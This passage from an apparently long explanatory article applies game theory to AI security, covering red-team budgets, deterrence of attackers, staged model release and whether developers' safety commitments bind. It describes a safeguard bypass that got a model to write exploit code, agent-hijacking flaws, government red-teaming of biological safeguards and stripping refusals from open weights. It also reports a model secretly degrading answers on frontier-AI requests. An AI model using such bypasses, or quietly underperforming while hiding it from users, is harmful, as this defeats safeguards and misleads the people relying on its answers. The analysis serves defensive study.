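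The gain also depends on the odds deterring almost all attackers. If some try anyway, the defender's payoff is still a(1 − 20t), where t is now the share of attackers who do so. Answering a quarter of the time is then better than always refusing only if t is below 1/20.

The defender's payoff also depends on how much an attacker gives up to make an attempt, which is often almost nothing with a language model. If that amount were 0.04 instead of 1, the defender could answer only 1 per cent of the time without attracting attackers, and its payoff would fall to 0.01.

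Even when attempts have their original cost, refusing three-quarters of harmless users serves them poorly. The developer might do better to commit to giving everyone a less detailed answer. If that answer is worth no more than 1 to an attacker, its value doesn't exceed the cost of asking. If it is worth 0.6 to a harmless user, the developer gets 0.6 instead of 0.25. The model can also give the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by asking again. AdvGame's deflections are similar, but AdvGame rewards them only for requests it has already labelled harmful.

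## How much should a developer invest before attackers respond?

A developer decides how many people will look for weaknesses in a model, and how quickly they can fix one, before attackers start probing it. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) treat this spending as the leader's commitment in a Stackelberg game in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. They first work out what the developer can achieve by continuing to test and repair the model, then introduce an attacker who responds.

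### How long it takes to find everything

Suppose N attacks work against a system. An attack can be a prompt, a whole conversation, or a prompt combined with particular tools and documents. In each round of testing, the developer has a probability of at least e of finding any given attack that still works. Before the next round, it repairs whatever it found, and later updates never undo a repair.

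A given attack then survives one round with probability at most 1 − e, and t rounds with probability at most (1 − e)^t. The probability that at least one of the N attacks survives is no more than the sum of their individual probabilities, which is at most N(1 − e)^t. This bound shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the developer will eventually repair every attack.

For N = 1,000 and e = 0.01, the bound falls below 5 per cent after 986 rounds. Majumdar and Chavan also give a simpler and slightly more cautious formula, ln(N/δ)/e, where δ is the acceptable chance that some attack remains. With δ = 0.05, it gives 991 rounds.

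The number of attacks matters much less than how hard they are to find. With a million attacks instead of a thousand, the developer needs 1,673 rounds. With a thousand attacks, but with e lowered from 0.01 to 0.001, it needs 9,899. Since e has to hold for every attack, the number of rounds depends on the attacks testers are least likely to think of.

A value of 0.01 also requires the developer to find many attacks in the early rounds. If all 1,000 attacks still work and the developer finds each with probability 0.01, it finds ten on average in the first round. If each round instead tests one attack picked at random from the 1,000, finding them all takes about 7,485 rounds on average, by Majumdar and Chavan's formula for this case. That average drops to about 519 rounds if the attacks fall into 100 families of ten and repairing one attack repairs its whole family.

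Testing can become less effective over time and still eventually find every attack, as long as the chances of discovery in successive rounds add up to infinity. If the chance of finding an attack in round t is 1/t, the developer will eventually find it. If the chance is 1/t², starting from round 2, there is a one-half probability that the developer never finds it. A developer that keeps a red team but uses it less and less may therefore never find some attacks.

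The assumption that repairs last is probably the hardest to meet, because further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Suppose the developer has a 1 per cent chance of finding each working attack in each round, and each repaired attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of working again after each round. If testing continues indefinitely, the number of working attacks will level off at about 91 of the 1,000.

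Majumdar and Chavan suggest guarding against this with two lists, one of known attacks and one of harmless prompts. Every new version of a filter must block everything on the first list and allow everything on the second, so a filter that blocks everything fails. They built a small demonstration in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The test covers only the cases on the lists, and extending it to a whole family of attacks would need a separate argument.

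### When the set of attacks keeps growing

Developers keep giving their models longer contexts and new tools, and each addition makes new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan prove that, under similar assumptions, the developer still eventually repairs each attack, but there may be no time at which it has repaired them all.

Suppose there are infinitely many attacks, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the developer permanently blocks attack t in round t. Every attack eventually stops working, but after round t, every attack numbered above t still works, so infinitely many remain.

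The same thing can happen when only finitely many attacks are possible at any one time. If one new attack appears each round and the developer finds each working attack with probability 0.01 per round, an attack lasts 100 rounds on average. In the long run, about 100 attacks will work at any time. The developer will eventually fix each of them, but an attacker needs only one that works now.

If the developer learns of an attack from a real incident, it can prevent a repeat but not the original harm. So the developer also has to consider how hard attackers will look for the remaining openings, which depends on what they expect to gain.

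### A race to find the weakness

In the game in the second half of the paper, both sides search for a single weakness. The defender moves first by buying a discovery rate m and a repair rate u. The attacker sees both rates, then chooses its search effort a, which costs it ca and lets it find the weakness at rate ra.

In any short interval, each side's chance of finding the weakness is proportional to its rate. The attacker therefore finds it first with probability ra/(ra + m), which is the probability of compromise. If the defender finds it first, it closes the weakness and the game ends. If the attacker does, it can use the weakness until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/u on average. Until then, the attacker gains v and the defender loses L per unit of time.

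The attacker's expected payoff is

(v/u) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

A little more effort raises the first term by vrm/[u(ra + m)²] per unit and costs c per unit. The attacker should keep adding effort until the two are equal, which happens when ra + m = √(vrm/(cu)). So its best response is

a = [√(vrm/(cu)) − m]/r,

or zero if this is negative. Even the first unit of effort is not worth its cost if mu is at least vr/c. At that point the defender has deterred the attacker. Below it, substituting the best response into the probability of compromise gives 1 − √(mu/θ), where θ stands for the threshold vr/c.

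The defender can reach the threshold by raising its discovery rate, its repair rate or both. Doubling the repair rate halves what a successful attack is worth, and so halves the discovery rate needed to deter attacks. Tools that double the attacker's search rate or halve its search costs double the threshold.

Unlike the attackers in the earlier games, this attacker always has exactly one best response, so the defender doesn't have to worry about how it breaks ties.

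### Is deterrence worth its price?

Suppose first that the repair rate is fixed. Let k be the price of one extra unit of discovery and m₀ the discovery rate the defender already has. If m₀ is too low to deter the attacker, the defender should buy full deterrence only if k is at most Lc/(2vr). If k is between that price and a second, higher one, the defender should buy some extra discovery and accept that attacks will continue. Above the second price, it should buy nothing.

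Majumdar and Chavan's examples use u = 1, m₀ = 1, r = c = 1, v = 4 and L = 8, which give a deterrence threshold of 4. Their formulas give the following results at three prices.

| Price per unit of discovery | Best discovery rate | Probability of compromise | Total expected cost | Cost of full deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 0.33 | 3.83 | 4.50 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 7.50 |

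If the defender spends nothing extra, it expects to lose 4. At a price of 1.5, deterring the attacker would cost more than the loss it prevents, but a smaller purchase is still worthwhile.

The distinction between what deters an attacker and what a defender should spend predates this model. In *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, Ebel and Mitra (2023) call the investment that makes attack unprofitable the "Price of Deterrence". In their model, the attacker pays for each attempt and succeeds if any attempt works, and the defender's investment lowers each attempt's chance of working.

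In one example, the attacker makes about 1.9 attempts if the defender invests nothing. An investment of about 2.15 raises this to 3.7, because the attacker needs more attempts to get in. Further investment makes those extra attempts less worthwhile, and at 6.88 the attacker gives up. The chance of a breach falls throughout, so a rise in attacks after a developer strengthens its defences doesn't mean the money was wasted.

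Ebel and Mitra find that the defender's best choice is always to invest enough to deter attacks, invest a smaller amount, or invest nothing. A small change in an attack's chance of success can change which of these is best. In another of their examples, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and gains the attacker the same amount, and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. If an attempt on the unimproved system would succeed with probability 0.79, their formulas imply that the defender should spend about $90,000 on deterrence. If the probability is 0.80, deterrence costs about $95,400, which is more than the expected loss of about $93,800 from doing nothing, so the defender should spend nothing.

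In an earlier model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, no attacker responds to the defender's investment, and the best investment never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss. The $90,000 in the example is about 96 per cent of the expected loss. Ebel and Mitra conclude that the investment calculated from a model without a strategic attacker is often too low.

In Majumdar and Chavan's game, by contrast, the best discovery rate changes smoothly with its price, because each unit of protection reduces the expected loss by less than the one before. In the $100,000 example, the last dollars before deterrence reduce the loss most, so stopping halfway is poor value. Neither paper measures which pattern fits AI systems, so neither shows whether a moderate budget is sensible for a developer.

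### Buying faster repair

A defender that can also buy repair may deter the attacker for less. Suppose discovery costs 0.6 per unit and repair 1.2, with both rates starting at 1. The cheapest way to reach the threshold of 4 is a discovery rate of about 2.83 and a repair rate of about 1.41. This costs 1.59 by Majumdar and Chavan's formula, compared with 1.80 for discovery alone.

Faster repair can also help when attacks continue. If discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, the best rates are 1.089 for discovery and 1.633 for repair. The probability of compromise is one third, as it was in the table above, where the defender could buy only discovery at the same price. But a compromise now lasts about 0.61 time units on average instead of 1, and the defender's total cost falls from 3.83 to 3.03.

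Majumdar and Chavan calculated the best investment for 25,921 combinations of discovery and repair prices. Each of the five possible regimes was best at some prices: no extra investment, discovery only, repair only, both with continued attacks, and deterrence. With the values they chose, deterrence is best if discovery costs at most 1 per unit or repair costs at most 0.25.

A second experiment fixed the prices at 0.6 and 1.2 and varied the attacker's cost of effort. When effort cost 0.125, the best plan was to buy no extra discovery and raise the repair rate to 2.40. This gave an expected compromise time of 0.30 and a total cost to the defender of 4.10, compared with 0.79 and 6.57 under the best plan that bought only discovery. When effort cost 0.6, deterrence became worthwhile, costing the defender 2.58 with both kinds of investment and 3.40 with discovery alone. Once effort cost 4 or more,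 the defender's existing capabilities were enough to deter the attacker.

Majumdar and Chavan also simulated the race. For the plan with prices of 1.5 and 2, the weakness was compromised in 33.4 per cent of simulated races, compared with a predicted 33.3 per cent. The simulation draws its waiting times from the distributions that the model assumes, so the close match confirms the algebra but isn't evidence about real attackers. They call their parameters "illustrative rather than calibrated to empirical attack data". A developer can't use these results to set a budget, but it can use them to see which quantities it would need to estimate.

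A developer that bought only automated testing or only human red-teaming might leave some attacks with no chance of discovery, because people and automated tools tend to miss different ones. The game simplifies this by having both add to the same discovery rate, so its defender should spend the whole discovery budget on whichever is cheaper per unit. A developer that took this literally could lose the coverage result, which requires that testing can find every attack.

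### What the leader saves

Majumdar and Chavan's formulas let us compare the leader's cost with its cost under simultaneous play, although their paper doesn't make the comparison. In the example, the repair rate is fixed at 1 and the discovery price is 0.6.

As leader, the defender buys three extra units of discovery, which brings m to 4. The attacker stays away, and the defender pays 1.80.

If both sides choose at the same time, each treats the other's choice as given:

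1. The defender adds discovery until another unit saves only what it costs. This gives 8a/(a + m)² = 0.6.

2. The attacker adds effort until another unit gains only what it costs. This gives 4m/(a + m)² = 1.

3. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 2a/m = 0.6, so a = 0.3m.

4. Substituting this into the second equation gives 4m = 1.69m², so m is about 2.37 and a is about 0.71.

The probability of compromise is then 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23.

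| | Discovery rate | Attacker's effort | Spending on discovery | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra investment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Simultaneous play | 2.37 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| Defender leads | 4 | 0 | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |

Moving first reduces the defender's total cost by about a third compared with simultaneous play, even though the defender spends more than twice as much on discovery. In simultaneous play, the defender treats the attackers' effort as fixed and counts only the benefit of winning the race more often. A defender that moves first also counts how much its investment discourages attackers' effort, so it invests more.

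Some of this gain comes from the attacker, whose expected payoff falls from about 0.21 under simultaneous play to zero when the defender leads. In the inspection game, the inspectee got zero either way.

A small shortfall also does less harm here than in the inspection game, where inspecting slightly too rarely led to certain cheating. Here the attacker can choose any amount of effort, so effort rises gradually as protection falls. If the defender sets m at 3.6 instead of 4, the attacker's effort rises only to about 0.2, and the defender's total cost is about 1.97, still well below 2.67.

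### The temptation to cut protection

Once the attacker has decided to stay away, the extra discovery gives the defender no further protection. If the defender could still change m, it would cut m from 4 back to 1 and save the full 1.80.

An attacker who foresees this will still attack. Against a discovery rate of 1, its best effort is 1, which gives it an even chance of compromise. The defender, expecting that much effort, would raise m to about 2.65. The attacker would then reduce its effort to about 0.61, and the defender would want to cut back again. Further adjustments lead to the simultaneous outcome, with m at 2.37 and a at 0.71.

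So the defender saves 0.87 only if it can't easily take its investment back, for instance because it has already spent the money or signed a contract. A developer is tempted to take it back whenever a year without attacks makes its red team look unnecessary. The team's work may have prevented attacks, but the accounts would look the same if there had been no attackers.

A defender may find it easier to make a credible promise about repair than about discovery. To go slightly beyond the model, suppose the defender could buy repair capacity after a compromise, at 1.2 per unit. It would want a repair rate of about 2.58, because every extra moment of compromise adds to its losses. The attacker can predict this without relying on any promise. The prospect of fast repair is a weaker deterrent if the defender needs months to hire and train an incident team, because it must then pay for the capacity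 before any attack occurs.

### Giving defenders the model first

A developer can also invest in defence by giving up revenue. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study an AI laboratory with a new model that is good at finding flaws in software. The defenders in this game are software companies that use the model to fix their products, and the attackers would use it to break in. The laboratory moves first by committing to a release schedule.

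The laboratory can release the model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders first and to attackers W rounds later. Attackers must use the previous model until they receive the new one. The laboratory's payoff is the defenders' payoff minus a penalty for each round it keeps the model from the public.

Defenders and attackers then race on each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also work backwards from the patch to the flaw. In each round, each side attempts one step, and its chance of success depends on the model that side has.

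To solve the race, Landolt and colleagues assume that it is zero-sum, that each side sees the other's progress, and that play ends after 48 weekly rounds. They used industry data to set how quickly users install patches. Nobody has measured the probability that each step succeeds, so they asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate those probabilities from published benchmark results.

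These estimates give a rough idea of why a head start helps. When both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, the attacker needs about 7 rounds on average to find a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, it needs nearly 12. (These averages follow from the estimated probabilities, and leave out attacks that start from a shipped patch.)

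Giving both sides a better model does little for the defender. When Landolt and colleagues switched both sides from GPT-4o, the weakest of the five models they compared, to Mythos Preview, the defender's payoff rose only from −13.79 to −13.22, while the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. They attribute this to the defender having more steps to complete, but that seems to be only part of the explanation. By the same estimates, when both sides use GPT-4o, the defender ships a patch after about 35 rounds, before the attacker has an exploit at about 39. The attacker moves ahead with later models because their estimated skill at writing exploits improves faster than their estimated skill at writing and testing patches.

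With two flaws to fix, the best release schedule for Mythos Preview gives defenders access 24 rounds early, or about 168 days. Compared with releasing it to everyone at once, this raises the defender's payoff by 3.48 and lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. With only one flaw, the best head start is 12 rounds.

The evidence for giving defenders some head start is stronger than the evidence for 168 days specifically. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated probabilities at random, giving defenders the model first was best in 80 to 95 per cent of draws, depending on which pair of successive models they considered. But they based the variation on disagreement among five versions of the same language model, which may share the same errors. The length of the head start also depends on the laboratory's cost of waiting. No public data exists for this cost, so they chose a value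 from the range in which a limited head start is best. They describe the result as a strategy, not a precise duration.

Anthropic similarly gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Mozilla reportedly used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public release. This is good evidence that defenders can use a head start, though it doesn't show how many of those flaws attackers would have found and exploited.

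The game has only one laboratory, and attackers can't get the new model early. If a competitor released an equally capable model in week 10, the remaining 14 weeks of the head start would protect almost nobody but would still cost the first laboratory money.

The schedule works even if attackers don't believe it, because it protects defenders by keeping a tool out of attackers' hands. By contrast, the investment in Majumdar and Chavan's game has its full benefit only if attackers expect it to last. But the laboratory still has to keep to its schedule. Landolt and colleagues note that the laboratory weighs its own cost of delay, so it may choose a shorter head start than would be best for society. If that cost rises after the window opens, the laboratory may also want to release the model early, while some defenders are still testing their patches.

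## Is releasing a safety-trained model a binding commitment?

The case for calling a developer the leader is that attackers face a finished model, and retraining it in response to each new attack would be too slow and expensive.

Part of this argument is about the order of moves, but moving first doesn't by itself give a leader an advantage. Von Stackelberg's first firm gained because it couldn't cut its output after the second firm had responded. In this argument, only the cost of retraining affects whether a developer can reverse its choice, and that cost applies to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer also chooses filters, a testing budget and a safety policy, and it can change all of these without retraining.

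Whether a choice binds also depends on how fast the attacker acts, because the choice has to stay in place from the moment the attacker responds until both sides receive their payoffs. Someone who tries fifty prompts in an evening will probably face the same defence throughout, but the developer may replace its filters several times while a group spends three months preparing an attack.

### Weights that anyone can download

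Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it on their own computers. This is the least reversible way to release a model, because once other people have copies, the developer can't recall them, patch them or make them refuse more often.

People who have a released model's weights can change them. They can train the model further until it stops refusing, or run it without the developer's filters. Releasing the model therefore commits the developer only to the original weights, and an attacker can still change how the model behaves.

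In the earlier example of the chemistry student and the poisoner, an answer is worth 4 to the attacker and each attempt costs 1. A model that answers a fifth of the time deters an attacker who can only send prompts. An attacker with the weights can remove the refusals and be sure of an answer, which is profitable if removing them costs less than 3. One person can remove them and share the modified model, so the cost to everyone else may be close to zero.

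A developer that publishes weights can still commit to limits on the model's knowledge by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker would then have to find that material and train the model on it, which is probably harder than removing a refusal. But the developer can't repair a mistake after release. In Majumdar and Chavan's race, its repair rate would then be zero, and no amount of testing would deter the attacker.

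### A hosted model can change in days

A developer that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can change the filters, replace the model or switch it off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company changed the filters and switched off the model within a month of release.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a technique that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, and restored access on 1 July. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99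 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Developers have fixed other failures faster. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws found by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body. Townsend, writing in SecurityWeek, gives dates for a flaw found by the security company Zenity. Aurascape, another security company, gives dates for a flaw it found itself.

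| Failure | Reported | Fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws that could let an attacker take over a ChatGPT Agent session | 2025 | Within one business day | OpenAI |
| A vulnerability in an OpenAI product | 4 August 2025 | Within two weeks | Aurascape |
| AgentForger, a hidden agent that took orders by email | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | Townsend |
| The Fable 5 bypass | By 12 June 2026 | By 30 June 2026 | Anthropic |

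These cases probably make patching look faster than it usually is. Companies like to publicise quick fixes, and Aurascape sells protection against such flaws. Some of the failures were partly ordinary software bugs, which engineers can often fix without changing how a model responds to requests. The Fable 5 bypass took the longest to fix, at 18 days, but that included a government review as well as engineering work.

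OpenAI also describes a longer exchange with the UK AI Security Institute. From May to August 2025, the institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute submitted more than a dozen reports. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to develop an attack that worked across the whole system, and it set off many moderation flags in the process. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but it would probably have banned an ordinary attacker who set off that many flags.

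In this exchange OpenAI was mostly a follower, since it saw each attack before choosing its response. Its defence improved because it wasn't committed to the first version.

### When the freedom to patch helps and when it hurts

Patching helps when the developer knows which attack it has to stop, like a defender who sees the attack before choosing between two filters.

The prospect of a patch can also deter attackers. Suppose an attack costs $30,000 to develop and earns $2,000 a day until the developer blocks it. It has to work for more than 15 days to make a profit. If the developer takes four days to fix a reported failure, the attack is unprofitable as long as someone reports it within 11 days. If a fix takes two weeks, someone has to report the attack within a day to keep it unprofitable. The dates in the table start from a report, so they leave out the time an attack goes unnoticed,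 which could easily be longer than the repair.

The developer's threat to fix any attack that works is credible without a commitment, since the developer will want to do so anyway. But it does not deter an attacker who needs only one answer, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent.

The same freedom to change a hosted model hurts the defender when deterrence depends on a policy the defender would rather drop, such as refusing most questions on a dangerous subject or spending heavily on testing. The developer could let the model answer those questions again in an afternoon, and attackers who expect that have no reason to stay away.

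The pressure to loosen a defence often comes from harmless users, because much of the inconvenience falls on them. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that it knew were probably harmless, and it says it will keep working to reduce these false alarms. Better classifiers could do this without helping attackers, whereas making the current ones less strict would also let more attacks through.

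Another of Fable 5's safeguards lasted two days in its original form. Anthropic wrote in its documentation that the model would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and, without telling the user, limit how well it answered them. After an outcry, Anthropic announced that it would make these limits visible, as Willison (2026) reported on 11 June. It kept the limits, and the change may well have been an improvement, but it shows how quickly a developer can revise a safeguard when its customers object.

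A developer would often do best if it could strengthen its defences freely but not weaken them. It could then patch new attacks, and attackers would have no reason to wait for it to weaken them. Majumdar and Chavan's list of known attacks, which every new version of a filter must block, could work this way. But an outsider would have to keep the list and be able to stop a release that failed, because a developer that kept the list itself could delete entries.

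### The slower side leads

The developer's speed limits how long an attack works, and it can also decide which side leads. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study people who change their behaviour to get a better result from an automated decision, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. Zrnic and colleagues argue that which side leads depends on how often each side updates, whereas earlier work assumed that the decision-maker leads because it publishes a rule and people then adapt.

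Who leads between a spam filter's owner and spammers depends on how often each side adapts. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past the current version, so the owner leads. If the owner retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, almost all of a week's emails will face a filter that has already adapted to them. The spammers then lead, because they do best by choosing emails that will do well after the filter reacts.

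A side that updates much more often than the other has time to reach its best response between the slower side's moves. The slower side is then effectively the leader and, if it learns well enough, ends up near its best commitment. Zrnic and colleagues call a decision-maker "proactive" if it updates more slowly than the people it judges and "reactive" if it updates faster.

The decision-maker may prefer to follow rather than lead. In a zero-sum game without mixed strategies, following is never worse than leading, as in the game with two filters. Zrnic and colleagues also find non-zero-sum games where both sides are better off if the decision-maker follows.

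This is their linear regression example with numbers added. A bank predicts an outcome by multiplying one feature of each applicant by a weight w. Without manipulation, the best weight is 1. Applicants can inflate the feature by up to 2, and if they all inflate it by m, the bank's predictions rise by mw. Before inflation, the feature has mean 0 and variance 1, so the bank's best weight is 1/(1 + m²).

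If the bank moves first, applicants inflate the feature by the full 2 for any positive weight it chooses, so its best weight is 1/5. If the applicants move first, they know that the bank will rely less on the feature the more they inflate it. Inflating by m gains them m/(1 + m²), which is highest at m = 1.

| Who leads | Inflation | Bank's weight | Applicants' gain | Bank's loss above the unavoidable minimum |
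|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both sides do better when the applicants lead, because the applicants hold back so that the bank won't discount the feature. Zrnic and colleagues also prove that neither side is worse off when the applicants lead in their logistic regression model. In simulations with 100 data points, the faster side made 100 or 200 updates for each update by the slower side. Both sides often had lower losses when the applicants led.

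However, the linear result holds only if the bank can't subtract a constant from every prediction. If it could, it could cancel the inflation exactly, and it wouldn't matter who led. The result also depends on the applicants acting as a group. When everyone inflates by 1 and the bank's weight is 0.5, a single applicant who inflates by 2 doubles their own gain, because one person has almost no effect on the bank's weight.

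A developer can update its filters faster than its weights. The weights may stay the same for months while attackers try new prompts every minute, so the developer is the leader when it sets its weights. But it can replace its filters within days or weeks, so it may be the follower when it sets them against a group that takes months to build an attack. That group has a reason to choose an attack that will survive a patch, such as one so similar to ordinary work that blocking it would stop many harmless users.

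A slow attacker might also use a working attack sparingly so that the developer doesn't notice and patch it, much as the applicants hold back. That would limit the damage. But many independent attackers probably won't hold back, since each one gains by using the attack before somebody else exposes it.

A developer should update its defences quickly where it is trying to block attacks and slowly where it is trying to deter them. In the inspection game, the inspector does far better as leader, so it would lose by changing its inspection rate whenever the inspectee's behaviour changed.

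Zrnic and colleagues assume that the decision-maker can measure how fast the other side adapts and then choose its own speed. If both sides can choose their speed, they may compete over who leads. If both want to lead, each has a reason to wait for the other, and they may never interact. The theory also requires a large difference in speed. If developers and attackers both adapt every few days, neither clearly leads, and simultaneous play may describe them better.

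### Budgets and published policies

Developers can also move staff quickly. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic transferred people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. This was an investment, but Anthropic could probably reverse it just as fast. Money spent on computers, data and trained classifiers is harder to recover, so it is a firmer commitment than money spent on salaries.

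A published policy seems firmer than a budget because breaking it is embarrassing. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

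Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) describes the targets in its new safety roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and gives three main reasons for restructuring the policy:

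- The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.
- Governments have turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and action on AI safety has been slow.
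- A single company may be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

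Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels in ways that were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's intent. Instead, it rewrote the policy before its models reached those levels. That is more honest than quietly weakening the definitions. But Anthropic still withdrew the promise before it became hard to keep, and a binding commitment is supposed to hold when keeping it is hard.

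Anthropic says the old policy led it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, and the safeguards for the third level have been active since May 2025. Attackers may therefore have faced a stronger defence than they would have without the policy. But Anthropic also says these safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so they don't show whether the company would have kept its word at a very high cost.

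The intended followers of Anthropic's pause pledge were mainly other companies and legislators, not attackers. Anthropic hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies and that governments would act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But governments had not acted as Anthropic hoped by 2026, and it would have borne the burden of a pause alone.

Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April 2026, version 3.2 on 29 April and version 3.3 on 26 May.

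### What could make a commitment bind

Reputation is the easiest commitment device to set up, since it needs no outside enforcer. Conitzer's two-by-two game shows how it could work. Suppose the two sides play every month, and after each month they play again with probability g. The leader gets 2 a month if it keeps its promise to play D and the follower believes it. If it breaks the promise, it gets 3 that month, but the follower stops believing it and the leader gets 1 a month from then on. Breaking the promise therefore gains the leader 1 that month and loses it 1 in every later month. The expected number of later months is g/(1 − g), so the leader does at least as well by keeping the promise if g is at least one half.

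If breaking the promise gained 10 instead of 1, g would have to be at least 10/11. Reputation therefore works best for small, repeated temptations, such as skipping a month of testing. It is weaker when a company believes a single decision could determine whether it keeps up with rivals. The follower also has to find out that the leader broke its promise, which is harder with a secret budget than with a published policy.

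The reaction to Anthropic's revision suggests that revising a commitment does some damage to a company's reputation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now see all such promises by AI developers as worthless. If people lose trust in the whole industry, the company that broke its promise bears only part of the harm, so concern for its reputation restrains it less.

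A contract can bind a developer if the other party wants it enforced. A business customer might insist on a deadline for fixing security flaws. But few customers would pay for a filter that refuses more of their requests, and they might willingly release the developer from a term that required one. Schelling saw the same weakness in the buyer's bet, which the third party could agree to cancel. A contract with an insurer that pays for damage from attacks would be harder to cancel, because the insurer would lose money if the developer reduced its protection against them.

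Outside auditors can reveal that a developer has broken a promise, but they usually can't force it to keep one. Anthropic's revised policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances, with little or no redaction. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and in February 2026 it said its models didn't yet require a review. An auditor who could block a release would bind a developer much more strongly than one who can only publish criticism.

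The law can penalize a developer for breaking its own safety framework. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers developers of the largest models, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The law also protects employees who report violations, which may make it harder for a developer to ignore its framework in secret.

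However, SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so withdrawing a promise is easier than breaking it. The maximum penalty is also less than 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue, so a developer that would save $20 million by ignoring its framework might accept one fine. The framework covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which leaves out most everyday misuse.

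SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. Anthropic says it meets such laws through documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the law may never have covered the pledge. Even if the law did cover it, Anthropic could have removed the pledge by publishing the change and its reasons, which is roughly what it did.

The US government's June 2026 order had a far larger effect than a $1 million fine, since it led Anthropic to withdraw its newest model three days after release. Afterwards, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. These promises may be more credible than the pause pledge, because the government has shown that it can penalize Anthropic heavily. But they bind Anthropic only on matters the government cares about at the time, and those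 priorities can change too.

Legislators can also rewrite the laws meant to bind developers. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on giving notice, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes this change and several federal attempts to override state rules, including a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

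Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). One pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could require more of developers but not less.

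## Can attackers see what the defender has committed to?

Even an irreversible commitment changes an attacker's choice only if the attacker learns about it. In the race to find a weakness, a defender that visibly raised its discovery rate to 4 kept the attacker away, at a total cost of 1.80. If the defender makes the same investment in secret and the attacker still expects the rate of 2.37 from simultaneous play, the attacker makes its usual effort of 0.71 and finds the weakness first 15 per cent of the time. The defender's total cost is then 3.01, compared with 2.67 if it had not tried to lead.

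Attackers usually see a defence only partly or with errors, so the question is how much of the defender's gain from moving first remains.

### A small error in what the follower sees

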